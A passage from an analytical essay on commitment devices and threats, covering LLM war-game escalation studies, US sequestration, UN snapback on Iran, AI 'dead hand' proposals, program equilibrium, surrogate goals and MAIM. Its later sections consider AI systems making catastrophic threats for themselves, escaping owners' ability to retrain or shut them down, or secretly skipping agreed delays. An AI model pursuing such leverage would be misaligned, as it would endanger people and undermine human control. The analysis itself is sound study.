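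In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

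These figures look much lower than Payne's, partly because they count single decisions instead of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of such games would include it, still far below Payne's 95 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and the tasks, since Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation, with no opponent to beat or territory to lose.

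The answers also depended on the details of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. The extra sentences raised the rate of nuclear choices for three models. When the researchers asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time for just 43 per cent of the escalation questions.

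This instability makes it risky to label any model a hawk or a dove based on Payne's results, which come from 14 games or fewer per model, played against other models and itself. It also matters for anyone who might want an AI system to make a threat on their behalf, because the target could not be sure a model would carry out the threat if it might give a different answer when asked again. Some threateners might welcome that uncertainty, but it would endanger them too.

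Simulations like these cannot show what a government would do. The models do not risk death or answer to voters, and nobody has observed a nuclear war to check their choices against. They were also trained on texts that include a great deal of Cold War strategy. If a model's reasoning resembles Schelling's, it may be repeating his arguments, so its behaviour is not independent evidence that he was right. A model's written explanation also may not reveal why it made a choice. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing, which makes the explanations more informative, but he accepts that they could still be rationalisations.

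The models in Payne's games also had no way to commit themselves to retaliating. A model could promise retaliation on one turn and ignore the promise on the next, and its opponent had this information. The low success rate of the models' threats is therefore weak evidence about threats that a machine would carry out automatically.

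## Negotiations held under automatic penalties

Governments can sometimes bind themselves in ways that the models in Payne's games could not. In 2011 the US Congress passed a law that would automatically cut federal spending if a committee failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. In 2015 the UN Security Council adopted a resolution that could bring back sanctions on Iran unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. In both cases the talks failed and the penalty took effect.

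### The American budget committee

By the summer of 2011 the US government had almost reached the legal limit on its borrowing, and Republicans in Congress would not raise it without a plan to reduce the deficit. President Barack Obama signed the Budget Control Act on 2 August, just in time to avoid a possible default. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Summary of the Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011) explains that the Act let the limit rise by up to $2.4 trillion and saved more than $900 billion over ten years, largely by capping annual spending. The Act left the harder decisions to a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats.

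The committee had until 23 November to find at least $1.5 trillion in further savings, and Congress would then vote on its plan without amending it. If Congress did not enact savings of more than $1.2 trillion by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts, known as sequestration, would begin in January 2013 to make up the difference.

Half the cuts would fall on defence, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half on other programmes, which mattered more to Democrats. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How the Potential Across-the-Board Cuts in the Debt Limit Deal Would Occur* puts each half at $54.7 billion a year if Congress enacted no savings. The Act assumed that lower interest payments would provide 18 per cent of the $1.2 trillion, which left $984 billion, or about $109 billion a year for nine years, to divide equally. Labonte and Levit (2011), in *The Budget Control Act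 of 2011*, cite Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that in 2013 the cuts would take 10 per cent from defence, 2 per cent from Medicare, the health programme for older people, and 7.8 per cent from most other programmes that were not exempt.

The automatic cuts were a milder penalty than those in the bargaining models. A deal that fell short of the target would still have reduced the cuts by the amount it saved, so the parties had a reason to agree on one. The debt limit would also rise whether or not the committee succeeded, which removed the danger of default that had forced the parties to settle in August.

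The trigger was also slightly unclear. The Act clearly put the White House budget office in charge of the cuts, but an analysis published by the Senate Budget Committee pointed out that it did not make plain who would decide whether a bill had saved enough. Nobody had to resolve the question, because the joint committee announced on 21 November that it had failed to agree on a bill. Republicans would not accept the tax increases that Democrats wanted, and Democrats would not make deep cuts to benefit programmes without them.

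### How Congress softened its own penalty

When the committee gave up, the cuts were still more than 13 months away, with a presidential election in between. Each party could hope to win the election and rewrite the law. On the day the committee failed, Obama promised to veto any attempt to simply get rid of the cuts, but in a televised debate in October 2012 he said they would not happen.

In January 2013 Congress postponed the cuts until 1 March and reduced that year's total by $24 billion, to about $85 billion. It did not agree on a replacement by then, so the cuts began. By late April the Federal Aviation Administration was sending air traffic controllers home without pay, and flights were running late. Within a week Congress let the agency move money from elsewhere to bring the controllers back.

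The automatic process lowered the spending caps by roughly $90 billion a year. A law passed in December 2013 restored about $63 billion of this over two years, and another in 2015 restored about $80 billion over the next two. Laws passed in 2018 and 2019 each raised the caps by around $300 billion over two years, more than the automatic process had cut. But Congress extended the cuts to Medicare and some other benefits beyond their original end date of 2021.

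The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *Economic Effects in 2014 of Eliminating the Automatic Spending Reductions* that ending the automatic spending cuts from the 2014 budget year would raise economic output in 2014 by 0.5 per cent and add the equivalent of 600,000 full-time jobs. The CBO said in a separate letter that cancelling the cuts would also increase government debt.

A penalty that its makers can cancel is a weak commitment. Congress could release itself, whereas Schelling's house buyer needed a third party to release him from his bet. Suppose two parties would each lose 40 units under an automatic penalty, and both think there is a 75 per cent chance that they will cancel it. Each then has an expected loss of only 10. Making the penalty harsher might not help, because it gives both sides more reason to cancel. If each would lose 100 units but both think there is a 95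 per cent chance that they will cancel, the expected loss falls to 5.

However, both parties had to agree to cancel the cuts, since Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. This helps explain why the cuts took effect. Both parties disliked them but disagreed about what should replace them.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, in return for relief from sanctions. The other countries in the deal were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. They wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its promises. But a Security Council resolution normally needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, so Russia or China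 could have blocked new sanctions.

The negotiators got round this by having the Security Council vote on keeping sanctions lifted instead of on restoring them. Under the resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), any country in the deal can complain of "significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day. A veto of that resolution would therefore bring the sanctions back, and no member could use its veto to prevent their return. The complaining country can stop the process, known as snapback, by reporting within the 30 days that the problem has been resolved.

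Even this carefully drafted trigger led to a dispute about who could use it. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to start snapback in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), the remaining parties argued that Washington no longer had that right, and the UN Secretary-General declined to act. Washington maintained that the sanctions had returned, but most other governments continued to treat them as lifted.

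Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. By September 2025 it held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). Britain, France and Germany, which issued the statement, would lose their power to restore sanctions on 18 October 2025. Because of the 30-day countdown, they had to start the process by the middle of September. If Iran could keep them talking past that point, it would escape the penalty for good.

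#### The last 30 days

In July the three European countries offered Iran a one-time extension of the deadline if it resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. American and Israeli forces had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, so the offer required Iran to negotiate with a country that had just attacked it. The Europeans started snapback on 28 August. Nichols (2025) reported for Reuters the next day that they were still offering to delay the sanctions for up to six months.

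On 9 September, during the 30-day countdown, Iran agreed with the IAEA on how inspections might resume. But Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) notes that the agreement set no deadlines for Iran and that nobody could have checked whether it was working before the countdown ended. Iran also offered to retrieve its near-bomb-grade uranium and dilute it in exchange for sanctions relief, according to media reports cited by Iran International, an exile news outlet. The Europeans rejected the offer.

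On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. Russia and China both voted to keep the relief, but they could not veto the return of sanctions because the resolution was to continue the relief. They could have vetoed an ordinary resolution imposing sanctions, even if it had received the nine votes needed to pass. A week later, the two countries proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. Western governments objected that the proposal would have required nothing of Iran in return.

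It is unclear how close the two sides came to an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested he and the French had made progress on a framework but that France could not get American approval. President Masoud Pezeshkian said the Americans wanted all of Iran's enriched uranium in return for three months' relief. "In a few months, they will make another demand," he said, in remarks L'Orient Today published. Both men had reason to blame Washington, but Pezeshkian's complaint fits Schelling's warning that the target of such a threat may fear further demands.

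The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

#### What followed

Iran responded by moving to suspend its new agreement with the IAEA. China, Iran and Russia said that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by failing to keep their side of the deal, and that the resolution and all the sanctions had ended on 18 October as planned. Most Council members believe the sanctions are in force, so governments disagree about whether the "automatic" penalty took effect.

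The United States and Israel began a second round of strikes in February 2026. Inspectors had still been visiting undamaged sites, but they then lost access to nearly everything, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that ended hostilities and gave them 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement, but they were fighting again by July. In September, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, as AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026) reports. Talks were still stalled in early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

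The first strikes of the war came before snapback, and Iran's nuclear programme gave its enemies other reasons to attack, so snapback should not be blamed for the war.

### Comparing the penalties

| | US budget cuts | UN sanctions on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffered | Both parties | Mainly Iran |
| Who could cancel the penalty | Congress and the president, at any time | The complaining countries for 30 days, then only the Security Council |
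| Whether the parties expected it | Obama said it would not happen | Iran's president expected it and refused anyway |
| What the deadline brought | No deal, even a partial one | New offers but no deal |

The budget cuts were less even than the equal split suggests. They reduced the deficit without raising taxes, so a Republican who cared more about taxes than about defence could tolerate failure as a way to get much of what the party wanted. Democrats had some protection too, because the cuts exempted Social Security, the public pension system. One side can prefer a penalty to the compromise on offer even when the penalty hurts both.

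Snapback was closer to a device that harms only the rival, which under the bargaining models should have improved the Europeans' terms. The threat was also believable, because restoring the sanctions would do the Europeans little harm and waiting would have lost them their only leverage. Iran still refused. A few hours before the deadline, Pezeshkian said that if Iran had to choose between the American demands and snapback, "our choice is the snapback", according to Iran International. He may have been presenting a defeat as a choice, but Iran did let snapback happen rather than meet the demands.

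One reason may be that the sanctions added less to Iran's troubles than the governments behind them hoped. American sanctions already kept much of the world from trading with Iran. The Soufan Center (2025) expected China, whose refiners had been taking more than 1.5 million barrels of Iranian oil a day, to go on buying large amounts. But Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026), thought enough countries observed the UN sanctions to impose a major economic cost.

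### Whether the penalties helped

Defenders of the budget penalty can say that it made the August 2011 agreement possible. The parties could not settle their differences over taxes and benefits before the government ran out of borrowing authority, and the promise of automatic cuts let Republicans accept a higher debt limit without a finished plan. The cuts saved money even though the committee failed. Once they began to cause harm, they also gave the parties a reason to negotiate the smaller budget deal of December 2013.

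The penalty was supposed to produce a better plan than the cuts, but it did not. Most later agreements were about how to escape it. The savings are also a poor measure of success, because both parties had chosen cuts they thought were a bad way to save money.

The most favourable evidence for snapback comes from the years before anyone used it successfully. The provision made the 2015 deal easier to accept by reassuring governments that they could reverse the sanctions relief they were giving. Iran then kept largely within the nuclear limits until 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. Snapback may have deterred cheating, although Iran also stood to lose the deal's benefits.

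Snapback has a weaker record of forcing new concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, attributes Iran's openness to inspectors in 2025 partly to concern about snapback and partly to fear of further attacks. The two motives are hard to separate. *UN Snapback Sanctions on Iran Now in Effect, Risks of War Rising*, from NIAC, a group that campaigns for diplomacy between the United States and Iran, argues that the Europeans spent their leverage "for no gain" and made Tehran less willing to talk. That seems right about the immediate result, since Iran moved to suspend the inspection agreement, the main thing the countdown had produced. But the restored sanctions kept some bargaining value. In June 2026, Iran's deputy foreign minister named ending the UN resolutions as the country's top priority in the new talks.

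Two failures are not enough evidence that automatic penalties make agreement less likely. Negotiators tend to adopt such penalties when ordinary talks have already gone badly, so these negotiations would be likely to fail often even if the penalties helped a little. Nobody knows what the budget committee would have done without the threat of cuts, or what Iran would have offered without a countdown.

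### Limited harm and catastrophe

Both harms were limited and reversible. Congress could restore the money it had cut, and the Security Council can lift the sanctions if no permanent member objects. So the parties could prefer the penalty to the deal, whereas nobody could sensibly prefer setting off Kahn's machine. The failure of these talks is therefore only weak evidence that people would refuse terms if the alternative were the end of the world.

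The debt limit is a rough comparison. Default would have been far worse for both American parties than the later spending cuts, and under that threat they did agree in time, largely by postponing the dispute and accepting a milder penalty if they failed to settle it later. They could not have done this under a device that required a final settlement.

A greater harm would also increase the pressure to cancel the penalty. Congress changed the law within a week when the cuts furloughed air traffic controllers and delayed flights, and it would have had a much stronger motive to stop a catastrophe. A threatener could prevent this only by making cancellation impossible, and would then lose the chance to correct a mistake. When governments disagreed about whether the United States could trigger snapback, the Secretary-General could wait, but an irreversible device would have had to apply the right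 answer the first time.

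## Whether AI actors could bind themselves to a catastrophe

Congress escaped its automatic budget cuts by passing new laws. To make a threat it could not take back, a government would have to give up that kind of escape, for example by giving a machine control over whether the threat is carried out. An AI system negotiating for its owner or for itself might also make such a threat, but it would first need a way to carry it out.

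### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal to put AI in charge of nuclear retaliation was meant to speed up the response, not to strengthen a bargaining threat. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving a president too little time to respond. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning time to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes.

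Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and order it. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, saw eerie similarities to the Soviet Perimeter system, but the proposal goes further because the AI would assess the incoming threat itself.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or station missiles close to its rivals so that they had as little warning as the Americans. The third option is itself a bargaining threat, since it makes the lack of a treaty more frightening in the hope of getting rivals to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin credit this approach with producing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range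 missiles. They concede that if one nuclear power refuses to take part, the result is a race for first-strike weapons.

They did not insist on using AI, and admitted that AI had failed many times and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars. But they renewed their call in a 2024 sequel, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the new weapons had changed little. Russia's Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so gives more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not a command base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from off the American coast were already a danger in the Cold War.

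O'Brien also objects that the machine might have false or incomplete information, a problem that remains even if he is wrong about the missiles. An enemy has good reason to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, and a war would damage the sensors and communications on which the machine relied. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that mastered the board game Go, but Go players can always see every piece. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. O'Brien thinks AI could help people make such connections sooner, but wants it only to advise them. He suggests cheaper ways to keep leaders in command, such as mobile command posts and a presidential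 aircraft that can refuel in the air.

O'Brien's argument is stronger. A system with six minutes to act would have to respond to warnings instead of explosions, and such a trigger would have fired during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Forces that can survive a first strike, which Lowther and McGiffin listed as an alternative, would let a president wait.

Automation might still shorten a dangerous standoff. War on the Rocks describes Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that responds automatically to the enemy's actions. An enemy that knows about the box has less reason to test its owner's resolve.

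### Automation as a tool of aggression

Lowther and McGiffin wanted a machine that would respond to an attack. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a government could use the same technology for aggression, as Russia does in their Estonia scenario. They argue that nuclear threats of this kind usually fail because the target may be able to retaliate and because there is a strong international norm against any use of nuclear weapons.

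Leaders have tried other ways to make such threats believable, including staking their reputations in public, pretending to be mad, and giving launch authority to officers who might be less cautious. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a machine can make a threat more believable still, because a computer will not hold back from an irrational launch unless somebody has programmed it to. Their surveys of British MPs and the public gave the idea some support.

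A state whose computer launched a nuclear weapon would still face retaliation, sanctions and isolation, so its leaders would have reason to hesitate before switching the system on. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of losing control may discourage some leaders. They argue strongly against building such systems, but think governments should prepare for adversaries who do.

### What governments have promised

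SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, records that France, the UK and the United States promised in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The commitment in the American nuclear policy review of the same year, quoted by SIPRI (2026), covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes their agreement as a sign of growing international consensus.

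The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds that China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States have endorsed the human-in-the-loop principle in some form, and that India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea.

None of this amounted to a binding agreement in late 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments readily disavow algorithms that launch weapons by themselves but have not formally renounced them. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states have no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop". China and India have not endorsed the declarations from a series of international summits on military AI, one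 of which produced a document that mentions nuclear weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls for the major nuclear powers to make a formal, preferably binding, commitment.

The timing for an agreement is poor, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 and a conference to review the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ended in May without agreement. Perry World House still sees AI as one of the more promising subjects for nuclear diplomacy, because worry about it has already led governments to cooperate a little. It also thinks people exaggerate how quickly an agreement would go out of date, since armed forces take years to absorb new technology. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by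 an American and a Chinese author, proposed steps for their two countries.

A promise about the launch decision doesn't cover much of what AI might do earlier. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) describes American interest in using AI to find an enemy's missiles and disable them before launch. A country that feared losing its weapons this way would have more reason to automate its retaliation. Kimball also warns that officers under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment. If they do, keeping a person in the loop may not add much of a check.

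These pledges are as hard to verify as automation itself. Russia has endorsed human control, but one of Perimeter's developers has written that the modernised system could retaliate automatically. Still, the pledges may be more effective against bargaining threats than against secret automation. A government that wants concessions has to tell its rival that a machine controls retaliation, which openly breaks the pledge.

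### What an AI system would need

To credibly threaten catastrophe if talks fail, an AI system would need the power to cause it, a commitment it could not undo, proof that its rival could check, and a clear test of whether the two sides had agreed. The table compares an AI system's position with that of a state that automates its weapons.

| Requirement | State with an automated arsenal | AI system that bargains |
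|---|---|---|
| Power to do the harm | Already has it | Has only what people give it or what it takes |
| Commitment it cannot undo | Leaders may keep a hidden override | Its owner can retrain, replace or shut it down |
| Proof the rival can check | Rival would need to inspect secret command systems | Rival would need to know which program is running |
| Clear test of "no agreement" | Sensors can detect an attack but not a failed negotiation | Two programs could settle on an exact signal, but people may dispute what it means |

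An AI system bargaining for itself might have an advantage over a government, because it might lose little in a catastrophe that killed people. Suppose the two are negotiating over how to divide 100 units, and if talks failed, the system would lose 5 units and the government 65. Under Nash's rule, the system gets (100 − 5 + 65) / 2, or 80 units. It would also need less help from a commitment device, since carrying out the threat would hardly hurt it. A system negotiating on behalf of people who would die in the catastrophe would not have this advantage if it shared their interests.

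### Programs that read each other

Negotiators can read a computer program to see exactly how it will decide, but they cannot do this with a human. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modeled games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by replacing their own program.

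Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to arm or hold back. The first number in each cell is what "our side" gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Our side holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Our side arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each. Suppose instead that both hand in this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, arm." The two texts match, so both sides hold back and get 3. A side that handed in any other program would face an armed rival and get 1 at most, so neither side has a reason to switch programs, even without a treaty or a court to enforce one.

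The same method works for threats, with a program taking the place of Nash's umpire. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, and failure to agree leads to a catastrophe worth 0 to each. One side submits a program that takes 90 if the other accepts 10 and otherwise causes the catastrophe. The other side's best reply is a program that accepts 10.

But the second side could have submitted a program that refused anything below 50, and then the first side's best reply would have been to ask for 50. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent, which in this example includes every possible division. His result shows how a program can make a threat believable, but not whose threat will win.

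His simplest program is also fragile, because an extra space in one text would make the two sides arm. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues solved this with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. These programs can recognise a partner whose code is written differently. But this approach works on short programs whose behaviour can be proved, and nobody can analyse the billions of numbers in a large neural network in this way.

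### Proof, replacement and attack

In Tennenholtz's model, players know that the program they read is the one that will act. A real rival would have to establish that the program it was shown controlled the weapons, that its opponent was not running a different one elsewhere, and that no person could override it, and it could not establish any of this from published code alone.

A proof can also go out of date, because developers often replace their AI models and a new version may not carry out the old one's commitments. Jensen and colleagues found that even an unchanged model can be inconsistent. A threatener could offer to give up the power to change its system, but it would then be unable to fix a mistake in a machine that could cause a catastrophe.

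Programs can remove some of the ambiguity about whether talks have failed. Two systems could agree that a deal exists only if both send a particular digital signature by midnight. People may still dispute whether the signer had authority, whether somebody forged the signature, or whether a network attack blocked it. An exact signal would not have settled the snapback dispute of 2020, which was about who had the right to use a carefully drafted trigger.

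A rival may also attack before the device is ready. Suppose it expects 50 units without the device and 10 once the device is running. An attack costs it 15 units and has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the device during construction. On average it gets

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 − 15 = 23,

which is better than waiting for 10. If it attacks after the device is running, and a failed attack sets off a catastrophe worth −1,000, its average falls to −280. The rival's best chance is therefore early, when it knows least about what the other side is building. Inspections that prove the device exists may also show the rival where to aim, so a threatener has reason to hide the device until it works and reveal it afterwards.

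### Committing before thinking

Programs that can predict each other may enter a stranger kind of commitment race. Suppose two systems will divide 100 units and each can work out how the other reasons. If the first discovers that the second will always insist on 90, its best choice is to accept 10. The second then gets 90 because the first learned of its commitment and adapted, even though the second may have made that commitment without thinking about its opponent.

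The outcome of this race depends on which system adapts to the other, not necessarily on which committed first. A system that studies its opponent carefully risks discovering a commitment that it then has to accommodate. Each system therefore has a reason to bind itself before it has thought much, when it is most likely to choose badly. If both do so, they may discover too late that their commitments conflict, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

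AI systems could be more prone than people to binding themselves to a catastrophe, because changing a program is easier than acquiring an unshakeable resolve. They might also bargain with strangers they will never meet again, so a reputation for bullying would harm them less. But a system intelligent enough to see the danger might find a way to avoid it. A rule that commitments become binding only after a delay would give both sides time to notice that their commitments conflict, but a system that secretly skipped the delay would have an advantage.

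*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online essay about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), originally argued that a system could protect itself by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The revised, more modest claim is that if both sides do race and their commitments conflict only slightly, the proposed solution would keep that conflict from becoming a disaster.

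### Refusing to give in

A target can also adopt a publicly known policy of never giving in to threats. Suppose a threatener gains 30 units if the target gives in and loses 5 if it carries out the threat. Threatening is worthwhile only if the target gives in more than one time in seven. A target known to refuse should therefore receive few threats, and those will come from opponents who doubt the policy, cannot change course or want to do the damage anyway.

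The policy requires a way to tell a threat from a hard bargain. A seller who refuses to go below a certain price is usually not making a threat, while someone who promises to burn down the buyer's house is. One common test is whether the other side would still want to do the harmful thing if doing it could not influence anyone. This test works in the arson case, but it is less helpful when two parties disagree about what division is fair and each regards the other's demand as extortion.

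Two refusal policies can then conflict. In the earlier example of bargaining with a risk-averse opponent, Nash's rule gave the first party about 66.7 of the 100 units when failure left both sides with nothing. Another respected rule, named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which would give the first party about 61.8. If the first party refuses anything below Nash's figure and the second refuses to concede more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky figure, a difference of about five units will lead to disaster, with each party believing it is standing up to a bully.

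The second party could avoid making disaster certain by refusing only some of the time. If it rejects the demand for 66.7 units slightly more than 7 per cent of the time, the first party averages less than the 61.8 it could have had by asking for what the second considers fair. The first party then has no reason to overreach, but most negotiations still succeed. If the first party would lose 1,000 units when a negotiation fails, refusing about one time in 220 is enough.

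This is a sensible way to handle everyday bargaining and perhaps a trade war. It is much less attractive when the catastrophe would kill everyone, because even one refusal in 220 is a terrible risk to take for the sake of five units. It also can't influence an opponent that has already bound itself and will not respond to the odds.

### Making the threat harmless

Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats less destructive, rather than trying to prevent every threat. Tobias Baumann proposed one in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018). The owner of an AI system gives it an extra goal that nobody cares about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres. If the system treats the making of the sphere as seriously as real harm to its owner, a threatener can get the same result by threatening to make the sphere.

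Suppose a threatener demands 30 units. If the owner refuses, the threatener can do 60 units of harm to the owner while losing 5 units itself. The owner's system pays 70 per cent of the time and refuses the rest. The threatener loses only 4 units by making the sphere.

| | Threat of real harm | Threat to make the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's average payment | 21 | 21 |
| Owner's average loss from carried-out threats | 18 | 0 |
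| Owner's total loss | 39 | 21 |
| Threatener's average gain | 19.5 | 19.8 |

The owner pays as often as before but suffers no damage when the system refuses. The threatener gains slightly because the sphere is cheaper, so it has a reason to switch.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Their version is "safe" because the parties do not have to predict how their representatives will bargain.

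For example, two governments send AI representatives to divide 100 units, and each representative can insist on 90 or give way. If both insist, a device makes each government lose 1,000 units. The governments agree to replace the device with one that destroys a worthless token and leaves both with 0. They also instruct their representatives to treat the loss of the token as a loss of 1,000 units. If the representatives bargain as they would have before, the result is the same except when both insist, and then each government is 1,000 units better off. Nobody needs to know how likely that is. If both representatives would insist one time in 100, each government gains an average of 10 units.

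This depends on the representatives treating the token as they would a real catastrophe. Each government would like its own representative to know that a collision is now harmless, because that representative could then insist on 90 without fear while the other gives way. If either government suspects the other of telling its representative, the bargain fails, and checking the representatives' instructions raises the same difficulties as checking any other program. The governments might also disagree over which harmless substitute to use, if a substitute favours one side.

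Surrogate goals have similar weak points:

- A threatener that suspects the system is only pretending to care about the sphere will go back to threatening real harm.
- A rival that wants the damage for its own sake, for example because it would win a war, has no reason to accept a substitute.
- Harmless threats may become more common, since making a sphere is cheaper and less shameful than hurting people. In the example, the owner is worse off if threats become more than about 86 per cent more frequent.

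A surrogate goal would be especially hard to use against a doomsday machine, because the negotiator would have to give up as much to prevent the creation of a platinum sphere as to prevent the end of the world. If an AI system began to cede a province to prevent the sphere, its government would almost certainly overrule it, and a threatener who foresaw this would keep the real machine. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* applies the idea to current AI agents, for which a smaller version, limited to money or property, is more plausible.

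### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a different kind of threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one state came close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and escalate to bombing data centres.

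The name invites a comparison with doomsday machines, but the two threats work in almost opposite ways.

| | Doomsday machine | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sensors detect a set condition | Officials judge that a rival is close to dominance |
| Who decides to act | Nobody, once the machine is on | A government, each time |
| Intended damage | Everyone dies | The rival's AI project fails or slows down |
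| Would the threatener want to act? | No | Yes, if it fears the rival's success enough |

A government that fears a rival's project might want to sabotage it, so it doesn't need a machine to make that threat credible. Sabotage would remove the thing the government fears, whereas setting off a doomsday machine achieves nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. Both sides would then have a reason to accept limits, because without an agreement they would face the threat of sabotage.

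Critics doubt that governments could identify the moment to act. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards dominant AI is gradual and hard to see. They also doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a rival, because the rival could spread its work across many sites. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that intelligence agencies could miss a breakthrough that did not need a conspicuously large data centre, or mistake ordinary work for a breakthrough.

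Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never depended on perfect knowledge or perfectly clear red lines. Nuclear powers have indeed lived with a good deal of vagueness, but it causes more trouble here because the threatened act is preventive. A government that waits too long may lose its chance, so uncertainty gives it a reason to attack early. One suggested line is the point at which AI takes over AI research, and Kimball quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that developers "could be close" to it. A project can approach that line over many months and cross it without anyone being able to identify an obvious moment when it did.

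MAIM leaves room to correct mistakes. Officials can check a report, begin with a small act of sabotage, or stop if the rival accepts inspections. An attack on another country's data centres could still lead to war, particularly if both countries have nuclear weapons. Automating the decision to attack would remove the chance to check reports, and a machine would have to determine whether a condition that experts cannot define had been met.

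### Threats over the long-term future

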